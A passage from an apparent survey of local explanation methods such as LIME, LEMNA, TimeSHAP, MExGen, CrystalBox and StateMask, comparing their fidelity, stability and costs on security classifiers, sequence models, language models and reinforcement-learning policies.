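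The table shows the results for the three datasets on which both LIME and LEMNA ran. Stability is the overlap between the top ten features in two runs. The chance column gives the overlap expected between two random lists of ten features. The times are for explaining the test set.

| Dataset | Features | Stability: chance | Stability: LIME | Stability: LEMNA | Sparsity: LIME | Sparsity: LEMNA | Seconds: LIME | Seconds: LEMNA |
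|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDFs | 135 | 0.07 | 0.116 | 0.381 | 0.785 | 0.970 | 194 | 2,297 |
| Phishing websites | 38 | 0.26 | 0.559 | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.935 | 18 | 517 |
| Network intrusions | 39 | 0.26 | 0.419 | 0.740 | 0.741 | 0.893 | 40 | 1,061 |

This time LEMNA was both more stable and sparser than LIME, the reverse of what Warnecke and colleagues had found. On PDFs, two runs of LIME agreed little more than two random lists would. LEMNA was still slower, taking 12 to 28 times as long. These conflicting results suggest that stability and sparsity depend heavily on the program and on how researchers prepare the data. For example, Shreekumar and colleagues rescaled the PDF features to a common mean and spread, while the two earlier studies converted them to zeros and ones.

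Shreekumar and colleagues also ran versions of the remove, transplant and keep-only tests that replaced removed features with random values instead of zeros. They report that XSEC consistently did better than LIME and SHAP. They don't say the same about LEMNA, although they say elsewhere that its fidelity was generally lower than XSEC's. This hints that LEMNA may have been more faithful than LIME, but the evidence is weak and comes from the designers of a competing method.

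They did not test LEMNA on two other datasets because it "does not support multi-class datasets". That must be a limitation of the program they used, since the published method can handle several classes.

Occlusion, which alters one feature at a time and records how much the output changes, did best in the removal test. Like LIME and LEMNA, it is a black-box method, but it gave the same explanation in both runs. It explained the PDF test set in 75 seconds, less than half LIME's time, and took about as long as LIME on the other two datasets. Like the greedy method in the 2016 experiments, it misses two features when either one alone is enough for the prediction. For a classifier with a few dozen features, an analyst who can only send queries could still reasonably try occlusion before LIME or LEMNA.

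## Local explanations for sequences after LEMNA

LEMNA assumes that neighbouring features in a sequence matter about equally. Later black-box methods drop this assumption. They change which parts of the sequence they perturb or how they perturb them, but mostly keep a simple linear surrogate.

In the review "Not one of the people I lent this toaster to liked it", the word "not" reverses the meaning of "liked" ten words later. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "negative" if "not" appears anywhere before "liked", and 0 otherwise. A sensible attribution gives each of these two words 0.5 and the other ten words zero. As in the sentence about the salesman, a tight fused-lasso threshold pushes LEMNA to spread the attribution over the words in between, such as "lent" and "toaster".

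Most new sequence models are transformers, for which the assumption is even harder to defend. A recurrent network has to carry "not" through ten updates of its hidden state, and Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) note in *TimeSHAP* that such networks seldom retain information from the distant past. A transformer uses attention, which lets the representation of each word draw directly on any other word in the input, however far away.

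### Segments of a time series

A heartbeat recording may contain thousands of points, each of which means little to a person on its own. Adaptations of LIME to time series therefore switch whole segments on and off. According to *Using a Local Surrogate Model to Interpret Temporal Shifts* (2024), LEFTIST was the first to do so, with segments of equal length, and TS-MULE then allowed segments of different lengths. *LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022) also changes how LIME alters the series and how it measures the distance between the altered series and the original.

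LIMESegment takes a single series of numbers and works as follows:

1. It compares short windows of the series and finds the most similar other window for each. Where adjacent windows have different matches, it may place a boundary between segments.
2. It removes a segment by replacing it with a background signal, built from a frequency that persists throughout the series.
3. It weights each altered series by its dynamic time warping distance from the original. This distance stretches or compresses the two series to line up their shapes before comparing them.
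4. It fits a ridge regression with one coefficient per segment.

Sivill and Flach report that this outperforms earlier adaptations of LIME on a variety of classification tasks.

Segments are a stricter version of LEMNA's constraint, because all points in a segment share one coefficient, but differences between neighbouring segments are not penalised. If the toaster review were cut into three equal parts, "Not one of the" and "toaster to liked it" would each get a coefficient of 0.5, and the middle part would get zero. The distance between "not" and "liked" causes no difficulty, although the explanation cannot separate "not" from "one of the". LIMESegment also fixes the boundaries before it queries the network, whereas in the fused lasso the network's outputs influence where the coefficients jump.

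Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *InteDisUX* that LIMESegment always uses three segments. Since it fills a removed segment the same way every time, only $2^3 = 8$ different series are possible, and most of the 100 samples it draws are duplicates. They consider this too little data for the regression. However, those eight series cover every combination of kept and removed segments, so querying each one once would remove the sampling noise entirely. The more serious limitation is that three segments may be too few to locate the parts of the series that the network uses.

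InteDisUX starts with many short segments, scores them with integrated gradients and merges neighbours. Because it needs the network's gradients, it is a white-box method. In its developers' experiments, it was more faithful than three LIME-based methods on 12 datasets and more robust on eight of them. To measure faithfulness, they reversed the most important segment in time and recorded how far the network's confidence in the correct label fell. InteDisUX also uses this score to decide which segments to merge, so the test favours it.

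Elaborate segmentation may not be worth the effort. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of dividing a time series into segments, including LIMESegment's, on five datasets and four classifiers. The number of segments mattered more than the method, and equal-length segments did better than most of the alternatives. The differences were negligible in most cases, with exceptions such as the explanations for one network on star brightness measurements. The study used SHAP, so the result may not apply exactly to LIME's regression.

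Papadeas and colleagues also found that dividing a segment's score by its length before ranking individual time points usually helps. A 50-point segment with a score of 0.5 contributes 0.01 per point, while a 5-point segment with a score of 0.2 contributes 0.04. Without the division, a deletion test would remove the 50 points first, although each one matters less.

### Events, features and cells

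Bento and colleagues wanted to explain a recurrent network that uses a bank's record of a client to estimate the probability that someone has taken over the account. The record is a table with a column for each event, such as a login or a payment, and a row for each feature, such as the amount or location.

The TimeSHAP paper considers three ways to adapt Kernel SHAP, the version of LIME's regression that estimates Shapley values, to recurrent networks. The first perturbs only the latest event and freezes the hidden state, so it assigns no importance to earlier events. The second treats the hidden state as one extra feature, which gives all earlier events a single combined score. The third, which TimeSHAP uses, perturbs the whole sequence and reruns the network from the start. It can replace entire events, a feature across all events, or single feature values with averages from the training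 data, then fits a linear model with Kernel SHAP's weights.

With 140 events there are $2^{140}$ possible combinations, so TimeSHAP first groups the distant past into one unit. It splits the record into an older and a newer part and calculates the Shapley value of each, which takes only four combinations. The newer part starts with only the latest event, and TimeSHAP moves the split back one event at a time. When the older part's value falls below a threshold $\eta$, TimeSHAP treats that part as a single event.

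The table shows the effect on 1,000 records the network flagged as fraud. Bento and colleagues allowed 32,000 sampled combinations per explanation, which is enough to calculate exact values for records of up to about 15 events. The last row gives the standard deviation of the Shapley values over ten runs, divided by their mean.

| | No pruning | $\eta = 0.01$ | $\eta = 0.025$ | $\eta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
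| Median number of events | 138.5 | 23 | 14 | 9 |
| Records short enough for exact values | 10.0% | 36.5% | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| Relative variation between runs | 1.71 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

They chose 0.025. At that setting the values still varied between runs by about as much as their average size, although events with values near zero can inflate this measure.

When TimeSHAP explains single cells, it keeps a cell separate only if it belongs to both an important event and an important feature, and it groups the rest. In a record of 60 events and 10 features, with two important events and three important features, this reduces 600 cells to 13 units: six single cells, five groups that each hold the remaining cells of one important event or feature, one group for the pruned past, and one for everything else.

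In one record of 286 events, the payment that the network had just scored contributed only 0.001 to a score of 0.84. A change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. It was followed by a login and then a payment, a pattern that fraud analysts recognise from stolen accounts. Across all flagged records, the latest event accounted for 41 percent of the score on average. The client's age also had high importance in the explanations, and a later audit confirmed that false alarm rates differed for older clients.

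The audit is useful independent support because it checked the network's behaviour, not just whether the explanation sounded sensible. But Bento and colleagues did not run deletion tests or compare TimeSHAP with LEMNA. Their claim that other methods would attribute the whole score to the latest event is true only of methods that perturb only that event, so it does not apply to LEMNA, which perturbs the whole sequence.

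If each word in the toaster review counts as an event, TimeSHAP handles the distant negation well. When the split falls just before "liked", the older part has a value of 0.5 because it contains "not". The value stays at 0.5 as the split moves earlier, until only "not" is left in the older part, so TimeSHAP prunes nothing. The twelve words have 4,096 combinations, few enough to compute exact values, and "not" and "liked" each receive 0.5.

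Pruning can still hide important events because it depends only on their combined value. If one old event raises the score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, their combined value is zero and TimeSHAP merges them.

### Changing the order of words

None of these methods reorders the input, so they cannot test whether order matters. *ReX* (Liu and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of a recurrent network that labelled "He never fails in any exam" as positive and "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" as negative. Anchors, a method that looks for a set of words sufficient for the label, explained both labels by the presence of "never" and "fails".

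ReX extends an existing method byptionally changing how it alters the text and what its explanations can describe. In addition to the method's own changes, ReX makes altered copies by deleting random words and swapping two neighbouring words. It also adds components that describe position, such as "'fails' comes directly after 'never'" or "'but' is the third word or later". For LIME, these components become extra columns of zeros and ones in the same linear regression, and the network still receives only ordinary text.

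The extra columns overcome a limit of the linear surrogate. For the toaster review, the statement "'not' comes before 'liked'" can be true only if both words are present, so it acts as a product of two components, a term that LEMNA lacks. Coefficients of 1 for this statement and 0 for each word describe the classifier exactly, at any distance.

However, ReX can hardly test the order of two words that are ten positions apart. In Liu and Zhang's experiments, it swaps only neighbouring words, so it must delete all nine words between "not" and "liked" before it can swap them. Almost none of the altered copies would therefore distinguish a classifier that needs "not" before "liked" from one that needs both words in any order.

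Liu and Zhang tested ReX on two sentiment classifiers, a recurrent network and a transformer, and on another recurrent network that detects anomalies in heartbeat recordings. For each input, they made 10,000 altered copies and used the surrogate to predict the network's output on each copy. Coverage is the percentage of copies for which the surrogate's value was far enough from zero to count as a prediction, and precision measures how often those predictions were right.

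| Network | Precision: LIME | Precision: with ReX | Coverage: LIME | Coverage: with ReX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, recurrent | 75.4% | 80.1% | 10.0% | 46.3% |
| Heartbeat anomalies, recurrent | 75.3% | 88.1% | 8.2% | 30.7% |
| Sentiment, transformer | 80.1% | 95.6% | 10.0% | 51.1% |

The gain on the transformer suggests that position matters in that model too. But ReX's own procedure generated the test copies, using deletions and swaps that ordinary LIME had not used in its fit. Also, only nine heartbeat recordings contained an anomaly. ReX was moderately slower, taking 43 seconds instead of 25 to produce an explanation of the recurrent sentiment classifier.

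In a user study, 19 computer science students predicted the recurrent classifier's output for new sentences. They were right 87.3 percent of the time with ReX's version of Anchors and 48.3 percent with the original. However, ReX's procedure had again generated the sentences, and the study did not include LIME.

### Explaining generated text

A language model that writes a summary has no single class probability to explain. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, introduce MExGen, which first turns the output into a number with a function they call a scalarizer. If the model reveals its probabilities, the scalarizer is the average log probability of the original output $y$, with $\ell$ tokens (words or pieces of words), given an altered input $x$:

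$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Suppose a two-token answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, so $S = -0.16$. If deleting a sentence from the prompt lowers the first probability to 0.3, $S$ falls to −0.71, so the sentence has an effect of 0.55. When a service returns only text, MExGen instead generates a new output for each altered prompt and measures its similarity to the original output, for example with BERTScore, which compares texts by their word representations. The explanation then depends on what counts as a change in meaning under the similarity measure.

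MExGen perturbs sentences first. It then splits the most important ones into phrases or words and repeats the process, leaving the other sentences whole. This saves many queries. With ten queries per unit, explaining a text of 40 sentences with 20 words each would take 8,000 queries word by word. Scoring the sentences takes 400, and scoring the 20 words of one sentence alongside the other 39 sentences takes another 590.

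At each level, MExGen can use one of three methods:

- **Leave-one-out** removes one unit at a time and records the change in $S$.
- **C-LIME** fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but limits the number of samples to a multiple of the number of units and removes only a few units at once. It is unrelated to Agarwal and colleagues' method of the same name.
- **L-SHAP** estimates a Shapley-type value for each unit by removing it together with various combinations of its near neighbours. Units further away always stay in place.

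If L-SHAP's fixed neighbourhood extends less than ten words, L-SHAP never removes "not" and "liked" together from the toaster review. Removing either word changes the output from 1 to 0, so both get high scores and the negation causes no problem. The short neighbourhood does cause a problem if a review calls the toaster "awful" and then, ten words later, "terrible", and either word is enough for the classifier. L-SHAP gives each word a score of zero because the other is always present. C-LIME can remove units from anywhere in the text, so some of its copies lack both words.

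The main experiment covered summarisation and question answering. Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of each input, up to 20 percent of its tokens, and measured how much the output score changed. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. PartitionSHAP, the default for text in the SHAP software, groups tokens into clusters.

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
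|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| News summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| News summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

The paper states that C-LIME consistently did best, but L-SHAP tied with it in one row and beat it in another. Leave-one-out, which needs just one query per unit, reached 86 to 98 percent of C-LIME's score. The test removes parts much as the methods do, so it also fails to detect what they miss.

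In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, significantly more people judged C-LIME to be faithful than judged L-SHAP to be. They also rated BERTScore above log probabilities. The participants were judging how faithful an explanation looks, and could not check their judgements against the model.

### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that extensive research has found that a language model's explanation of its own answer can be plausible without reflecting how the model reached that answer. Gradient methods also can't be used on commercial services, which leaves perturbation, and researchers continue to adapt LIME for this purpose.

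The largest model in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests had 20 billion parameters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies MExGen with L-SHAP to Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, three newer open models with seven or eight billion parameters each. It first scores each sentence in a passage, then scores the words in only the top-ranked sentence.

Even at ten queries per sentence, a 200-sentence contract would need 2,000 queries before any individual words were assessed. Each query would contain nearly the whole document. *Focus-LIME* (2026) uses a proxy to select the neighbourhood for its perturbations, aiming to raise fidelity without increasing total computation.

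*RoPE-LIME* (2026) queries the commercial model only once. A smaller open model then calculates how probable that original response is after each change to the prompt. The distance used to weight the altered copies compares the words themselves, so removing "not" can count as a larger change than removing "the", unlike in LIME's default kernel. Using the smaller model reduces fidelity, because the coefficients describe how the prompt affects that model rather than the commercial one. If the distant "not" affects the commercial model but not the smaller one, the explanation will be wrong about the commercial model, and further queries to the smaller model cannot reveal the error.

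Other work focuses on how the text is altered. Deleting "liked" from the toaster review leaves "Not one of the people I lent this toaster to it". *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model fill such gaps with fluent text, and reports that this produces more stable and plausible explanations than random deletion or unrestricted rewriting. The result still depends on the replacement, since "returned" might barely affect the classifier's output, while "hated" could make the review favourable.

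Fidelity is also harder to test on large language models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests which mask parts of the input are unreliable for these models, partly because a model may answer from what it learned in training. If a passage states that Paris is in France and the user asks where Paris is, deleting the statement will not change the answer. LIME would correctly give the statement a weight near zero, but the user would learn nothing about where the answer came from. The paper adds that unnatural text can trigger other behaviour, such as a refusal, which a similarity-based scalarizer would record as a large effect of the missing words.

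There is little sign that anyone uses LEMNA for these models. *LIME-LLM* compares itself with LIME, SHAP and a recent generative variant called LLiMe, but not with LEMNA. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* lists leave-one-out, LIME and Kernel SHAP as the available perturbation methods, and also omits LEMNA. Two papers cannot establish that nobody uses it, but they fit the wider pattern. When Shreekumar and colleagues ran LEMNA as a baseline in 2026, they applied it to tables of security features.

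## What a local explanation of a policy's action leaves out

When LIME or LEMNA explains a policy, the input is the state vector and the output is one number from the policy. If the policy chooses among separate actions, the number is the probability of the action it chose, $\pi(a \mid s)$. If the action is a quantity, such as the rate at which a computer sends data, the surrogate can predict that quantity directly. LEMNA is a black-box method, so it works on feedforward policies as well as recurrent ones, although Meng, Wang and colleagues (2020) state in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* that it can only explain recurrent networks.

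### A video player's choice of bitrate

Online videos come in short chunks, each stored at several bitrates. A higher bitrate gives a better picture but takes longer to download. The buffer holds video that the player has downloaded but not yet shown, and playback stalls if the buffer runs out. Suppose a policy picks the high bitrate when the buffer holds at least 10 seconds and throughput is at least 3 Mbit/s, and the low bitrate otherwise. An operator wants to know why it picked the high bitrate when the buffer held 30 seconds and throughput was 3.1 Mbit/s.

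With binning off and sampling centred on this state, LIME draws each measurement from a normal distribution around its current value. If all samples have equal weight and the buffer's distribution has spread $\sigma_b$, the buffer's coefficient $\beta_b$ converges to a value that satisfies

$$\sigma_b\,\beta_b = \Pr(\text{throughput} \ge 3)\;\varphi\!\left(\frac{30-10}{\sigma_b}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The left-hand side is the change in the surrogate's prediction when the buffer grows by one spread. The same formula with the roles exchanged gives the weight of throughput.

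| Spread of buffer and throughput | Weight of buffer | Weight of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s, 0.1 Mbit/s | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 10 s, 1 Mbit/s | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| 20 s, 2 Mbit/s | 0.13 | 0.34 |

With the narrowest spread, almost no copy has a buffer below 10 seconds, so the buffer gets no weight. Wider spreads give it some weight, but in the last row about one copy in eight has a negative buffer or throughput.

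LEMNA would give yet another answer if it blanked measurements by setting them to zero. Either an empty buffer or zero throughput alone makes the policy choose the low bitrate, so a tight fused-lasso threshold would give both measurements a coefficient of about 0.5. Zero is seldom a neutral value for a policy's inputs; an empty buffer, for example, is an emergency.

A decision tree with two splits can represent the whole rule. It first checks whether the buffer holds at least 10 seconds and, if so, whether throughput is at least 3 Mbit/s. An operator can see from the tree that throughput is just above its threshold and the buffer is far above its own, which the coefficients don't show. The narrow explanation is still correct about small disturbances, because only a disturbance to throughput could change the choice.

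### The action and the return

LIME queries only the policy, so its explanation of an action leaves out how the action affects playback. Meng and colleagues studied Pensieve, a bitrate policy trained by reinforcement learning, with 4-second chunks and a top bitrate of 4.3 Mbit/s. With the same settings, a faulty player might ignore the buffer and pick the top bitrate whenever throughput is at least 3 Mbit/s. A chunk at that bitrate contains 17.2 Mbit and takes 5.5 seconds to download at 3.1 Mbit/s. The viewer notices nothing if the buffer holds 30 seconds of video, but playback stalls for 3.5 seconds if it holds only 2. LIME would give the same explanation in both states, apart from sampling noise, because the policy responds identically.

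A feature can determine an agent's action without affecting its performance. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives the example of an agent that plans a route through a city. At one junction, the agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise, and both routes are equally short. An attribution for the action should give the sign a large score, even though the sign contributes nothing to the agent's performance.

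A Shapley value could explain three separate things about a policy. Each has its own payoff $v(C)$ for a set $C$ of known features. We write $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ for the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ is in state $s'$ when those features have their current values.

- **Behaviour.** The payoff is the average probability of the chosen action, $\sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$.
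- **Value.** The payoff is $\sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,V^\pi(s')$, where $V^\pi(s')$ is the expected return from $s'$.
- **Performance.** The payoff is the return the agent would actually collect from $s$ if it had to act on the features in $C$ alone whenever it was in $s$, and acted normally everywhere else.

LIME explains an agent's behaviour but not the return it earns. Applying an explanation method to the value function does not measure performance either, as Beechey and colleagues show with a grid of four squares. The best move is always north, which leads to a return of 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones. With no information about the agent's position, the expected return is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces it to 8, so the row gets a value attribution of −0.5. But the agent would go north whatever it knew, so knowing the row does not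 affect its performance.

In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the value function is constant and every square gets an attribution of zero. This includes the squares that show when to block, even though the player might lose if it could not see them.

For an agent that never returns to state $s$, the definitions imply a simple link between performance and behaviour:

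$$\phi_i^{\text{performance}} = \sum_a Q^\pi(s,a)\,\phi_i^{\pi(a)}$$

Here $\phi_i^{\pi(a)}$ is feature $i$'s attribution for the probability of action $a$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and following the policy afterwards. With two actions, a feature's performance attribution is its behaviour attribution for one action multiplied by how much that action's expected return exceeds the other's. Suppose throughput has a behaviour attribution of 0.4 for the high bitrate. If the high bitrate's expected return is 0.1 higher than the low bitrate's, throughput contributes 0.04 to performance. If the high bitrate causes a stall and its expected return is 20 lower, throughput contributes −8. At the junction, the sign contributes zero because both actions have the same expected return.

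The formula also accounts for a result Beechey and colleagues report from another grid. In one square, the horizontal position contributes more than the vertical to the probability of the best move, but both contribute equally to performance. Knowing the horizontal position also makes the worst move more likely.

Performance attributions take a lot of computation, because they require the probabilities $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ for every set of features, as well as simulated episodes to estimate the returns. The 2023 experiments calculated everything exactly, in games with at most about 175,000 states. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, extend the theory and rename the three targets behaviour, predictions and outcomes. They argue that earlier applications often failed to distinguish the three. *Approximating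 Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the computation by training models that share it across states. The training can also use data collected under a different policy.

### Comparing the futures of two actions

A performance attribution measures how much knowing a feature contributes to performance. An operator may instead want to know why a controller chose one bitrate over another. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2023) compares two states with similar histories. A trained controller picked a medium bitrate in one and a high bitrate in the other. LIME's top features for both bitrates in both states were recent download times, chunk sizes and the buffer, so they did not help explain why the choices differed.

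This comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so a feature that makes one action more likely must make others less likely. If there were only two actions and LIME fitted the same features to the same samples, its coefficients for one action would be the exact negatives of those for the other. The same features should therefore appear at the top of both explanations, with the difference in their signs. But even from signed coefficients, the operator cannot learn that the high bitrate would have stalled the video.

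CrystalBox explains an action by its expected consequences. It requires a reward that is a sum of meaningful parts, which for video are picture quality, changes in quality and stalling. The expected return then divides in the same way:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi_{\text{quality}}(s,a) + Q^\pi_{\text{change}}(s,a) + Q^\pi_{\text{stalling}}(s,a)$$

To estimate the parts, CrystalBox runs the policy in a simulator that replays recorded network conditions. Some runs begin with an action the policy would not have chosen, so the data also cover the alternatives. CrystalBox then adds up the discounted rewards of each kind and trains a neural network to predict the three totals from a state and an action.

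In the first of the two states, the predictions showed less stalling with the medium bitrate. In the second, they showed no extra stalling with the high bitrate, which offered better quality. Patel and colleagues also used CrystalBox to examine a controller that lowered the bitrate in apparently good conditions. This controller had a weight of 100 on stalling, and the risk of stalls dominated its decisions to lower the bitrate. Controllers with a weight of 25 or 10 made fewer such decisions.

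CrystalBox needs a simulator, recorded conditions, and rewards at nearly every step. Patel and colleagues call it model-agnostic, but their predictor learns from fewer samples by reusing the policy network's internal representation of the state, so this version is not a black-box method.

CrystalBox also leaves out which inputs influenced the action, which LIME estimates. A policy may have learned to map states directly to actions without comparing future returns. For the faulty player with 2 seconds of video in its buffer, CrystalBox could show that a lower bitrate would have been better, but not that the buffer level had no effect on the player's choice. An analyst could test for that by changing the buffer level and checking whether the policy's action changes.

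### How the agent got into the state

A local explanation takes the state as given, although the agent's earlier actions helped produce it. Suppose the connection slows to 2 Mbit/s while the player's throughput estimate, an average over several chunks, stays above 3 Mbit/s. Each chunk at the top bitrate now takes 8.6 seconds to download and adds 4 seconds of video. Two such chunks reduce the buffer from 15 seconds to 5.8, and the player switches to the low bitrate. LIME with a moderate spread would correctly identify the short buffer as the reason. But an operator who wants to prevent the drop in quality needs to know that the throughput estimate was slow to fall and that the player had chosen the top bitrate twice before switching.

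In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) consider it unsuitable to explain a sequence of decisions by the input features of each one. They instead group states into abstract states and draw a graph of how the policy moves between them, so a user can see each decision and what usually follows it. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* also groups states by how the policy moves through them, then selects the important states. In such a method, two states can be close because one leads to the other, even if their measurements differ greatly.

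A LIME explanation can cover part of the past if the state vector contains it. Pensieve's input includes the throughput of earlier chunks, and LIME can give each of those measurements a weight. The weights describe how the policy uses the measurements, but not how its past actions changed the buffer.

Off-distribution copies are also more likely when the input is a measured history, because its entries constrain one another. If the last chunk contained 17.2 Mbit and took 5.5 seconds, its throughput was 3.1 Mbit/s. A copy that changes the throughput to 1 and keeps the other two numbers describes a download that no network could produce. Beechey and colleagues point out that earlier work applied the SHAP software to policies in a way that assumes features are independent. They avoid impossible states in their own payoffs by averaging only over states the agent visits.

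That remedy can give credit to an input the policy ignores. Suppose a car has two speed sensors that always agree, and its policy reads only the first. Knowing either reading reveals the other, so averaging over visited states gives both sensors equal credit. An analyst can find out which one the policy reads only by making them disagree, which never happens on the road. Impossible copies are therefore useful for studying what the network computes, although they are poor evidence about how it behaves in use.

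### The moments that decided an episode

In a game of Pong, the agent makes hundreds of moves, and most have no effect on who wins. Explaining each move locally would give the operator hundreds of lists of features without indicating which moves to examine. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), some of whom also developed LEMNA, raise this objection in *EDGE* and instead identify the time steps that contribute most to the final reward.

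EDGE uses recorded episodes and their final rewards, without access to the policy network:

1. A recurrent network reads the states and actions of an episode and produces a numerical summary of each step and of the whole episode.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, converts each step $t$ into a single number $f_t$. It takes into account both the similarity between steps and the similarity between episodes.
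3. A linear regression predicts the final reward as $y = \sum_t w_t f_t + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise.

The coefficient $w_t$ indicates the importance of step $t$. As in LIME and LEMNA, the explanation comes from the coefficients of a regression, but here the features are time steps and the output is the reward.

The basic version uses the same coefficients for every episode, so the fortieth step is equally important in all of them. This is implausible for a video player, whose connection may fail at any time. Guo, Wu and colleagues suggest adding the steps that correlate strongly with the important ones in a particular episode, or using a small neural network to produce separate coefficients for each episode.

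EDGE can also highlight a sign of the outcome rather than its cause. In a lost game of Pong, it highlighted the last few steps, in which the agent missed the ball. Those steps predict the loss very well. Guo, Wu and colleagues interpret them as evidence that the agent was out of position, but it must have got into that position earlier.

One way to test whether the steps highlighted by an explanation matter is to replay the episode up to those steps, make the agent act randomly there, and let the policy finish the game. The environment generates every state after the change, so the test never produces a sequence of states that couldn't occur in the game.

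Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, build the explanation itself from this kind of intervention. They train a second network, the mask, which looks at each state and decides whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. If $\eta(\bar\pi)$ is the expected total reward of the original agent and $\eta(\pi)$ that of the agent with the mask, training aims to minimise

$$|\eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi)|$$

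while replacing as many actions as possible. Without that second aim, the mask could succeed by never interfering. The probability that the mask leaves an action alone is the importance of the state. In Pong, the agent can move randomly while the ball travels towards its opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach its own paddle. Across ten tasks, the masked agents' total reward differed from the original by about 5 percent on average.

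StateMask could distinguish the two states in which LIME gave the faulty player identical explanations. With 30 seconds in the buffer, even the largest chunk arrives in time, so the mask can replace the player's choice with a random bitrate. With 2 seconds, the choice changes how long the video stalls. But the player picks the bitrate that stalls the video longest, so a random one would improve the reward. The mask doesn't show whether the player chose well, because it measures only how much the choice matters.

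Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the mask may miss important states whose positive and negative effects on the reward cancel out. The method also needs many episodes with random actions, so in practice it requires a simulator for any system where mistakes are dangerous.

Later work has built on both methods. *RICE* (2024) trains the mask more efficiently and uses the critical states to improve the agent. *MAGIC-MASK* extends StateMask to several agents that share information about masked states, and *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses EDGE's Gaussian process model in a defence against agents with hidden backdoors. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) needs only videos of the agent. It trains a network to predict the return from the frames, then finds the critical frames by masking.

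The outcome can be something other than a reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes History eXplanation based on Predicates, a method for finding the actions in a sequence that contributed most to a condition at its end. For the player, the condition could be that the video has stalled.

### A rule for all states

Meng and colleagues write that network operators typically want simple, deterministic rules that connect inputs to actions. Local explanations are a poor source of such rules, even for the policy with two thresholds. With narrow perturbations, LIME gives weight only to throughput when the buffer is at 30 seconds and throughput is 3.1 Mbit/s. At 10.5 seconds and 8 Mbit/s, it gives weight only to the buffer. At 30 seconds and 8 Mbit/s, every perturbed copy gets the high bitrate, so both weights are zero. All three explanations are faithful, but an operator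 would have to guess that they come from the same rule.

A tree fitted to many states avoids this guesswork. When Meng and colleagues converted Pensieve into a tree, the tree's top two layers split on the bitrate of the previous chunk, which existing hand-written methods did not do. An operator would be unlikely to notice this pattern in the overall policy from individual explanations.

Trees of real policies are much larger than the one with two splits. Pensieve's tree had up to 1,000 leaves before pruning, and another version had 200. A reader can't take in 200 leaves as a simple rule but can follow the path from the top of the tree to the decision for a single state. That path is itself a local explanation, and it is only as reliable as the tree's imitation of the network in that state.

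### When one action is the question

These gaps matter less when an action does not affect later states. If a news site chooses a headline for each visitor and the choice does not affect the next visit, there is no sequence to explain. The operator may still want to know how much better the chosen headline was than the alternatives, which requires data on rewards.

A local explanation is also the right tool when someone disputes a particular action. Suppose a car braked sharply with an empty road ahead and the driver behind ran into it. The investigator already knows the critical moment and its consequence. She needs to know which measurement triggered the braking, and a rule for all states might be too coarse to identify it. LIME requires only the recorded state, suitable ranges for the measurements and permission to query the policy, while CrystalBox and StateMask would need a simulator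 of the road.

She should start with perturbations about as large as the sensors' errors, to see whether a slightly wrong reading could have caused the braking. If the explanation points to the distance sensor, she can replace the recorded distance with the true one, keep the other inputs the same and query the policy again. This tests the suspected cause without relying on the surrogate.

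## How LIME and LEMNA compare with other explanations of deep policies

Meng and colleagues tested both LIME and LEMNA on policies that control computer networks. They found that decision trees imitated the policies better than either method, and took this as support for using trees to explain such policies. Other researchers have compared LIME, though not LEMNA, with rival methods on agents that play games.

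### Turning a policy into a tree

Meng and colleagues built Metis, a framework that uses tree distillation, or training a decision tree to imitate a network's decisions over many states. They applied it to Pensieve, which chooses the bitrate for a video player, and to two agents from AuTO, which schedules data transfers, or flows, in a data centre so that they finish sooner.

| Agent | What it decides | Values in the state | Output |
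|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Bitrate of the next video chunk | 25 | One of 6 bitrates |
| AuTO, long flows | Priority, speed limit and route of a long flow | 143 | One of 108 actions |
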